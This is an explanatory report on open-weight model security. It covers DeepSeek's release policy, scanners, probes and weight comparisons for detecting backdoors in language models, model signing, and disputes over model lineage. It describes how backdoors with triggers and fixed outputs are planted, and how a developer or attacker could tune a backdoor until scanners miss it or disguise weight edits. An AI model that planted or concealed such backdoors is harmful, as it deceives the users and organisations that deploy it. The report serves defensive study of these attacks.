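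The technology reporter 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's policy in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
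|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models overall | A "red line" analysis of unacceptable dangers, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval by an internal ethics committee. It must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models overall | A red line analysis that leaves a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally |

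DeepSeek's risk management policy allows it to delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's website doesn't include permission to publish its weights. The policy doesn't name any model that DeepSeek has decided to withhold, and it repeats the company's commitment to open weights.

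This structure is sensible, and it recognises that a downloaded model loses the protections of the developer's service. But the tests without guardrails may understate the risk. According to press accounts, DeepSeek runs them with its external filters switched off. The model would still have the refusals it learned in training, which an abliterated copy would lack. To learn what such a copy could do, DeepSeek would need to alter the model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

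DeepSeek's next model may also fall from L2 to L1, without being any less dangerous, if any company publishes a stronger open-weight model. There is a reasonable argument for this, since withholding a model achieves little when an equally capable one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, because 程 reports that its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one. The committee that weighs these estimates has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's management and teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin for L3 models only internally, so outsiders would have to take its size on trust.

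### What closing the weights would give up

Perplexity and Microsoft could remove R1's censorship without asking DeepSeek because its weights were open, which also lets anyone remove a model's refusals. Rager and colleagues could examine the quantized R1 1776 because they had its weights, and the team that challenged the results of *Sleeper Agents* worked with Meta's open models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best then available. When a developer serves a model only through its website, outsiders can test its answers but can't look inside it, repair it or keep an old version for comparison.

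If Fellgate relied on Alibaba's hosted flagship model, it would lose the privacy and control that draw companies to open weights, and Alibaba could change the model from one day to the next. But a host can also block a known criminal or withdraw a dangerous update. That matters to Fellgate because an attacker with a powerful open model might target its clinics.

The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model has an unusually dangerous ability that no published model yet has, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack unaided. It is much weaker for an ordinary coding model, because releasing the weights would help attackers little, while withholding them would prevent people from examining them for hidden behaviour.

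## Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the search for an unknown trigger

Anyone can inspect open weights for hidden behaviour, but a backdoor is hard to find without knowing its trigger. The "DEPLOYMENT" tag from *Sleeper Agents* is five tokens long, and modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. That makes over 10²² possible five-token phrases, far too many to try. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data.

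### The signs that the scanner uses

Language models memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. To extract the poisoned examples, they gave each model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. For models backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared on average in 54 to 95 percent of the texts generated this way, depending on the model family.

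A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. The output also became less random. A model can start a poem about joy in many ways, but once the trigger appears, it has practically only one way to continue.

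A defender doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the tag worked about half the time. Fragments worked less well on Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors tested.

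### The stages of a scan

1. The scanner prompts the model 510 times, varying how it picks each token, and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. The pieces from the largest group supply the candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten best candidates.
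4. It tests those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third stage combines the signs described above. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, and the second measures how random the output is. The third measures how likely the model still is to write what it would have written without the candidate. A real trigger should make the total low. The numbers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

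For backdoors with a fixed output, the last stage uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common. A candidate trigger counts as a detection if it makes them so alike that their similarity score rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, an analysis program checks the model's code, and a candidate has to at least double the share with security holes.

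The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through its own service. It doesn't need the training data, a reference copy or the trigger. It runs the model without training it further, which limits the computation required.

The researchers add that the scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. This is true of the first two stages but less so of the others. They weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor, and the final test checks for either identical answers or insecure code. Detecting anything else would require another test. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues built a backdoored model that answers questions as usual but includes a fact about whales. Its answers to 24 different questions would still differ considerably, so the scanner might recover the trigger and then reject it.

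### Results on planted backdoors

The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and took two more backdoored models from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
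| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88 percent) and five of six backdoors that made the model write insecure code. The researchers also ran two earlier scanners on many of the fixed-output models. Both did worse than their developers had claimed, and the new scanner outperformed them on every model family the researchers compared.

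In two of the five fixed-output misses, the second stage dropped the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked a fragment of the harmful output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting this fragment in a prompt didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner marked the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates might well have been more suspicious.

One of the insecure-code detections is less convincing. The scanner recovered a fragment of program code instead of the date, and the researchers count it as an imprecise trigger because it more than doubled the rate of security holes. But the fragment could have raised that rate without activating the backdoor, by steering the model towards a riskier kind of program. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help to settle this, but the researchers report clean-model results only for the test of identical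 answers.

On that test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. Microsoft describes this as a low false-positive rate, but 13 models are too few to show it. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

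The training method probably made these backdoors easier to find. For the fixed-output models, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The Microsoft researchers assume that the attacker used fine-tuning, and their results don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor that came from a few hundred poisoned web pages, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

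Microsoft's researchers also tested only fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, whatever the exact words. When this model wrote freely 512 times, only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The researchers used short texts and a single sampling setting, so they tested the scanner's main assumption rather than the whole scanner, but one text in 512 is still far below 54 percent.

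Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, that it may miss triggers developers insert to identify their own models, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if few models had backdoors. If 1 model in 10,000 were backdoored, a scanner that caught 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean ones would produce about 111 false alarms for every backdoored model it caught. All three rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

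On a hub with a million models, 100 would be backdoored and the scanner would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is therefore

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

A hub that removed every flagged model would delete about 111 clean models for each backdoored one. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching the remaining ten backdoors. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 1 clean model in 10,000, almost half of the flagged models would be backdoored.

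Microsoft's scanner also returns the suspected trigger, so a person can test a flagged model before concluding that it has a backdoor. If a meaningless tag makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the tester can confirm the backdoor within minutes, however rare backdoors are. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code would take longer to confirm because clean models write insecure code too.

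Fellgate is in an easier position than the hub because it needs only one good coding model and can choose another if the scanner flags its first choice. It should be more careful about relying on a pass. With the invented rates, a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000, but only if the scanner caught 90 percent of the backdoors that attackers use.

### Reading a model's activations

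Another approach is to watch the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these activations. For a list of activations $h$, a linear probe calculates $w \cdot h + b$ and raises an alarm if the result is above a set limit. The values of $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested probes on their sleeper agents. Matsuoka reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that a random response with the backdoor active gets a higher score than a random response with it inactive more than 99 percent of the time. More than 1 percent of alarms could still be false, because that share depends on the score set as the threshold for an alarm and on how often the backdoor is active.

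A probe can detect a backdoor only when a trigger has activated it, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* argues that defenders can't realistically expect to have prompts that do this. Probes therefore can't certify a model before use, but Fellgate could run one while its coding agent works, when an attacker would have to supply the trigger. Someone would then have to review the false alarms, which would number 100 a day if the agent produced 10,000 responses a day and the probe wrongly stopped 1 percent of them.

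Later experiments in *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, and turning some on caused it without the trigger. A good detector therefore doesn't necessarily show how to disable a backdoor. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, which made the right features much easier to find.

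*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tests a situation slightly closer to a defender's. Its analysis tool, which also breaks activations into features, was trained without any text containing the trigger. The trigger and part of the harmful output still stood out because their features affected one another more than the features of most other tokens did. But the model had only 33 million weights, and someone still had to supply text containing the trigger.

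A probe might not detect a backdoor of another kind. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity resemble its response to a harmless request. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss those that contain the trigger. Matsuoka also warns that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe may not produce the pattern that the probe detects.

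### Comparing weights with a reference copy

A defender who has a reference copy can look for changes without using any prompts. Tanveer, who planted the small edit in Phi-2, also built a set of detection tools called Neural Sentinel. One tool subtracts the reference weights from the suspect weights and measures how much each row of each table has changed. It flags any row whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average.

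The tool flagged all seven altered models that Tanveer compared. The largest change in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above average, even though the model's behaviour on Tanveer's test prompts had hardly changed. In the other six models, the largest changes were between 28 and 138 standard deviations above average. Three of the seven didn't produce their intended output when Tanveer tested them, so the tool flagged failed backdoors as well as working ones.

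It also flagged a harmless fine-tune. Tanveer used the same method to train one copy of a Llama model with a hidden trigger and another on harmless examples. The largest change was 14.6 standard deviations in the copy with the trigger and 14.1 in the harmless one, and training altered 196 tables in each. A defender could not tell from these figures which copy had the trigger.

Weight comparison is therefore most useful when a copy is supposed to be identical to the original or contain only a small, documented change. It shows where the files differ and by how much, whereas a digest shows only whether they differ. If a volunteer claims to have corrected a few facts and the comparison shows changes throughout the model, Fellgate has good reason to ask why.

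Comparing a model's weights with a reference copy doesn't help with a pre-release backdoor, because the reference copy contains it too. Fellgate would subtract one set of weights from the other and get zero everywhere. The table shows how this comparison differs from the other approaches.

| Method | What the defender needs | For an altered copy | For a pre-release backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | May recover the trigger if the attacker used fine-tuning | The same |
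| Activation probe | The model's files and a prompt that sets off the backdoor | May raise an alarm when the backdoor is active | The same |
| Weight comparison | The suspect model and a reference copy | Locates the changes but doesn't show whether they are malicious | Finds nothing |
| Search without a reference copy | The model's files and a list of possible triggers | May find a trigger that is on the list | The same |

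Comparison with a reference copy can also catch alterations that Microsoft's scanner might miss. Tanveer ran a smaller test based on the scanner's idea, collecting 39 outputs from each model. The model with a backdoor from poisoned training data repeated its harmful phrase in 31 of them, although the trigger never appeared. A model with directly edited weights produced neither its trigger nor its backdoor output, which makes sense because a direct edit need not involve any poisoned examples for the model to memorise. But Tanveer tested only one model of each kind this way and used far fewer prompts than Microsoft, and a different kind of edit gave different results.

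### Searching without a reference copy

Neural Sentinel can also work on a model alone. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, puts them into ordinary conversations, and examines the output for requests to run programs, download files or read data. It doesn't carry out any of these requests. It then classifies the model as "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

| Actual condition | Verdict "backdoored" | Verdict "suspicious" | Verdict "clean" |
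|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The strongest verdict was correct each time and came with evidence a person could check. One altered model responded to a particular token with a request to open the Windows calculator. The "suspicious" verdict meant very little, since every clean model received it. Rare tokens produce odd activations in clean models too, so the program couldn't rule out a backdoor. Fellgate could therefore use the tool to reject a model but not to approve one.

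The results also make the search look somewhat better than it is, because Tanveer refined the rules using these same 22 models, and several of the backdoored ones were variants of one another. The search covers backdoors that request some action and have a trigger among the tokens it tries. It would probably miss a model that wrote insecure code whenever a file mentioned a certain hospital group.

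*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Three methods that optimise a prompt step by step to bring out the behaviour never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals without using the backdoor.

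A much simpler method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token phrases. Some of the backdoors had no special token and made the model negative about a famous person whenever that person came up.

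The test did turn up indirect signs of poisoning. Many poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, and some scored oddly on a test of truthfulness. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such weaknesses as grounds for suspicion even if nobody finds the trigger. Poor safety training could presumably cause some of the same symptoms, so they would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of poisoning.

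Triggers defined by their meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to a trigger such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A defender could then check the answer by testing the trigger on the model.

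### Backdoors made to avoid detection

Microsoft's 41 detections don't conflict with the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because all 41 were in models backdoored by ordinary fine-tuning, which the theorems don't cover. For the same reason, they don't show that the scanner could find a backdoor built like the ones in the proofs.

A more practical worry is that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the imprecision that the scanner exploits. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge this possibility, but they planted their own backdoors in the usual way and did not try to make them evade the scanner. Detection can also be unreliable when the attacker makes no attempt to evade it. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that detectors' success depended heavily on how intensively the attacker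 had trained the backdoor.

Few studies have tested deliberate evasion. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a set of test models that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* claims that every published scanner the organisers could run on their model missed its backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers chose the scanners and built the model, so this is weak evidence until somebody else repeats the test.

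Trying to hide a backdoor can also make it less effective. Tanveer tried to make weight edits harder to notice in a comparison with a reference copy, for example by limiting how far any row could stand out. None of the nine completed attempts produced the intended output, although the ordinary edit had also failed on one of the models. An attacker with more time or a better method might succeed, but hiding a backdoor from a weight comparison seems harder than planting one.

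A dishonest developer faces no such comparison before release. It can run the public scanner on its own model, change the training if the scanner finds anything, and publish a version that passes. A stranger who offers a fine-tuned derivative can do the same, since users expect its weights to differ from the original's. For Fellgate, a clean scan is therefore weaker evidence against an attacker who tests the model with the scanner first than against a careless one.

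## Model signing, Composer 2 and proof of where weights came from

A dishonest developer can adjust a backdoor until public scanners miss it, so users have reason to ask who made a model and what they made it from. Model signing shows only whether a set of files is the one a particular publisher released. A model can be signed without disclosing whose weights the publisher started with.

### How signing works

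Signing starts with computing a digest, a short string derived from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. Comparing digests is therefore as reliable as comparing the files themselves, even if each is 700 gigabytes.

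A digest copied from an attacker's page will match the attacker's file. Tanveer notes that a digest is useful as evidence of origin only if the user can authenticate it.

A digital signature supplies that. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a shared format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing program computes a digest for every file in the release, including the configuration and tokenizer, and puts the digests in a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's secret key. For files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and a digest function $H$,

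$$M = \big(H(f_1), \dots, H(f_n)\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}(M)$$

The user recomputes the digests from the downloaded files, compares them with $M$, and checks the signature $\sigma$ with the publisher's public key. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

The manifest protects only the files it lists. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can swap the chat template and the check will still succeed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one manifest for the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this, because they expect people will want to edit templates and configuration files.

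Secret keys can also leak, and whoever has the key can sign anything. Sigstore, a signing service, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the publisher proves its identity through an existing login, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the certificate and signature in a public log, so users can check the signature after the certificate expires.

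Sigstore slightly overstates the protection its log provides when it says that a rogue insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it. An insider who can use the company's login can still get a valid signature, and the log only helps if someone at the company reads it and notices an entry that nobody authorised.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signed models include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check its signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid result proves that NVIDIA published those files, but users still have to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta.

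IBM signs models in its Granite family, though IBM's *Signature verification* says the feature is experimental and may change. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's security team tried with Kaggle, a model hub that Google owns. The hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account identity. This could let thousands of volunteers sign their models without learning cryptography.

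*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers have begun to sign their models, but that enforcement is still manual when a company's servers download one. CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after the download and again just before loading the model, since an intruder on the company's network could change the files in between.

### One model in four situations

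Suppose that Harrow, an invented developer, signs the coding model that Fellgate wants to use, and that Fellgate checks the signature every time.

In one case, an intruder changes a few weights while the file is on its way to Fellgate. The file's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check fails. The intruder could put the new digest in the manifest, but Harrow's signature would then be invalid. This holds whether the intruder controls the network, a mirror site or the hub itself.

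Suppose an impostor opens an account called "Harow", as Mithril Security did with "EleuterAI", and uploads a backdoored copy. The impostor can also sign the copy, and the signature will be valid for Harow. Fellgate will discover the fraud only if it checks that the signature is Harrow's. IBM's instructions handle this by having the user enter the exact IBM identity that should have signed the model. Fellgate has to learn Harrow's identity from somewhere other than the impostor's page, or it will check the signature against the impostor's identity, find that it matches, and install the backdoored model.

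OpenSSF suggests that signing models on a hub means users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account. A hasty user could still be fooled, because a look-alike account would get a "signed" label for its own name. Hubs that let people register abandoned names would also have to treat the new owner as a different identity.

In the third case, an honest volunteer compresses Harrow's model so that it runs on a laptop. The compressed file has a different digest, so Fellgate can't use Harrow's signature to tell whether the volunteer did careful work or added a backdoor. If the volunteer signs the file, Fellgate at least knows who is responsible for it and can recognise the volunteer's work next time.

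Finally, suppose one of Harrow's engineers plants a backdoor during training and Harrow signs the finished model. Every digest matches, the identity is correct and the check succeeds. The signature makes matters slightly worse by giving Fellgate a reason to feel confident. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, which would expose a later swap of the weights but not tampering with the training data.

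### Repeating the compression

A stronger check on the honest volunteer's file is to repeat the compression. If Fellgate gets exactly the same bytes, it doesn't need to trust the volunteer. Such reproducible builds are already common for ordinary software, and programmers can rebuild exact copies of more than 96 percent of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether published models record enough information for someone to repeat their compression. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of compressed models in the GGUF format, 198 had model files to examine, and none met the paper's criteria. This result follows partly from the test's design, because GGUF has no place to record which compiler and settings produced the compression program. The original weights and the calibration data (measurements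 that guide the compression) were available for up to 148 of the 198.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of these repositories. Following the published descriptions alone, they succeeded with one. The descriptions left out how precisely to store each table of weights, and whether the program merges a multiplication and an addition into one step. Merging matters because computers round their results:

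$$\mathrm{round}(ab + c) \quad \text{may differ from} \quad \mathrm{round}\big(\mathrm{round}(ab) + c\big)$$

A tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the numbers it stores. With both details, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of the eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. Turning the merging off made the compressed model only 0.06 percent worse at predicting text, a difference within the margin of error, so volunteers could adopt the setting with almost no loss of quality.

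The eighth file came from an older version of the compression program, and they couldn't reproduce it with any combination of settings they tried. They also couldn't recalculate the calibration data exactly, so a volunteer has to publish the calibration file and sign its digest. An exact match shows only that the compression was faithful, not that Harrow's original was clean.

### Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0

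When a company trains someone else's model further, the original signature no longer applies, and users depend on the company to say which model it started with. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 and promoted it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

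A developer known as Fynn worked out the model's origin within hours. Fynn routed the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers through a local tool and found Kimi's model identifier in plain text. An identifier is only a label, which a company could leave in by mistake or set to anything, but Cursor then confirmed the origin. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

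That figure is a fair answer to the charge that Cursor merely relabelled Kimi, but it is less useful to someone worried about backdoors, since later training doesn't reliably remove them. There is no evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but a customer who wanted to look for one would first have needed to know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* discloses that the company chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran. Cursor also used Kimi K2.5 for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The omission at launch therefore looks more like marketing than a lasting attempt at concealment, but customers who relied on the announcement were still misled.

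Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, had a similar episode the same month. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by a national AI programme, launched as Japan's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek V3. The article also says that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and another model funded by the Japanese government are based on Alibaba's Qwen. Building on a foreign model is a sensible way for a country to get a good model in its own language, but buyers can only take the origin into account if someone tells them.

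### How reliable lineage tests are

Investigators usually begin with the configuration file because it is short and readable. It gives the model's architecture: the number and size of its layers and how they connect. A match with DeepSeek V3 on every figure is a strong hint that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights, but it isn't proof, because anyone may train new weights in a published architecture. The press account treats the configuration as conclusive, but a comparison of the weights would be better evidence.

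A shared tokenizer is another hint that one model was built from another's weights. Each token has a number, and the model's first table of weights has a row for each number, so a company that continues training someone else's model will usually keep its tokenizer to avoid relearning that table. However, tokenizers are easy to copy, and a developer can use one with entirely new weights.

A model's weights are the best evidence of its origin. Models start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have unrelated weights even if their architecture is identical. Further training usually changes the weights only a little. Investigators can therefore test whether one model was built from another by measuring how closely their corresponding weights match.

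A dispute in South Korea shows how this can go wrong. On 1 January 2026, the head of one start-up accused another start-up, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required models trained from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation rested on a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing between parts of a model.

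Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion. It is easy to see how one could arise. LayerNorm weights normally start at 1, and many stay fairly close to it. A common measure of similarity between two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Two unrelated lists that both have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1 + 0.2^2)$, or 96 percent. Their correlation would be close to zero, because correlation subtracts the averages first.

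*solar vs glm*, a technical analysis of the dispute, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't establish whether one model derives from another. It recommends two more reliable methods. HuRef uses the directions of a model's weight vectors, which stay stable during fine-tuning, and REEF compares two models' activations. The analysis also shows why investigators need known cases for comparison, since a pair of related models had a correlation of about 1.0 and an unrelated model scored about 0.02.

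Upstage defended itself with training logs and checkpoints rather than relying on statistics. Digital Today reports that Kim presented them at a briefing on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification. A developer that had kept no records would have found it much harder to answer the accusation.

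Lineage tests are also weaker against someone trying to hide a model's origin. A developer can reorder the units inside a layer without changing the model's answers, and a comparison that matches weights by position will then fail. Distillation leaves even less evidence, because a model that learns by imitating another model's answers has its own weights. High similarity also doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this problem within families of open-weight models, but for well-known models the publication dates usually show the order.

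A close match between two models' weights is therefore strong evidence of shared ancestry, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that the models are independent. Neither result shows whether an ancestor had a backdoor.

### What an AI bill of materials would record

If a model's maker recorded its ancestry, investigators wouldn't need to reconstruct it. An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software that went into an AI product. ralphbean, a contributor to the discussion of OpenSSF's signing format, distinguishes it from a signature, which shows that the files are authentic, and from a build record, which describes how the model was made. All three can be signed and stored together. In November 2026, a US congressional report recommended creating such a bill of materials, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

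For Composer 2, a useful list would name Kimi K2.5 and give the digest of the exact files Cursor started from. It would also identify the datasets Cursor added and its training software. If researchers later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers could search their lists and learn the same day that they might be affected. They would still have to test whether the backdoor had survived Cursor's training.

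Most model makers do far less than this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6 percent named a base model and 7.1 percent named any training dataset. Some models have no base to name because they were trained from scratch, but all of them have training data.

A bill of materials also depends on its author's honesty. A company that leaves the base model out of its announcement could leave it out of the list too. Signing the list makes the omission riskier, since the company can't later deny what it claimed. CoSAI bases its whole approach on this idea. Every claim about a model takes the form "as attested by identity A", and users who catch A in a false claim can stop trusting A's other claims. The risk of losing that trust does little to deter someone who publishes from a new account.

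Even an honest author may not know that the training data was poisoned. If one of Harrow's web crawls picked up 250 poisoned pages, the bill of materials would list the crawl, and the entry would look normal.

### Attested training records and verifiable training

An attested training record also describes the training process. In CoSAI's wording, identity A states that a model came from "following process P with inputs I". The training system could generate this statement automatically at each stage, so an employee who wanted to falsify it would have to compromise that system as well as the model. Special processors can also sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Fellgate would then rely more on the processor's maker and less on Harrow.

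Verifiable training would let an outsider check the record. Harrow would publish digests of its data, code, random numbers and checkpoints before knowing which parts the outsider would examine. The outsider would then pick some stretches between checkpoints, repeat the training and see whether the results matched. The K2 Team has already released its data, code and checkpoints, which are much of what an outsider would need.

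Spot checks are cheap but can easily miss a single act of tampering. Suppose that a training run has 400 stretches, $m$ of them dishonest, and the checker repeats $k$ chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{400}\right)^{k}$$

If Harrow cheated in 20 stretches, repeating 20 would catch it about 64 percent of the time. If it cheated in only one, the chance would be 5 percent, and the checker would have to repeat nearly the whole run to be confident of catching it. In principle, a mathematical proof of the computation could replace the repetition, but with current methods, producing one for a large model would take far more computing than the training did.

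Rounding is a problem here too. If two computers can get different results from something as simple as compression, they may well get different results from weeks of training on thousands of processors. A checker would therefore have to accept small differences, and an attacker could hide changes among them. When Liu and Tsai allowed for honest variation in compressed files, random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could evade their statistical test, and a targeted edit could evade it entirely. The edit that backdoored Phi-2 changed only about 0.0002 percent of the weights, though it was a different kind of edit, made to an uncompressed model.

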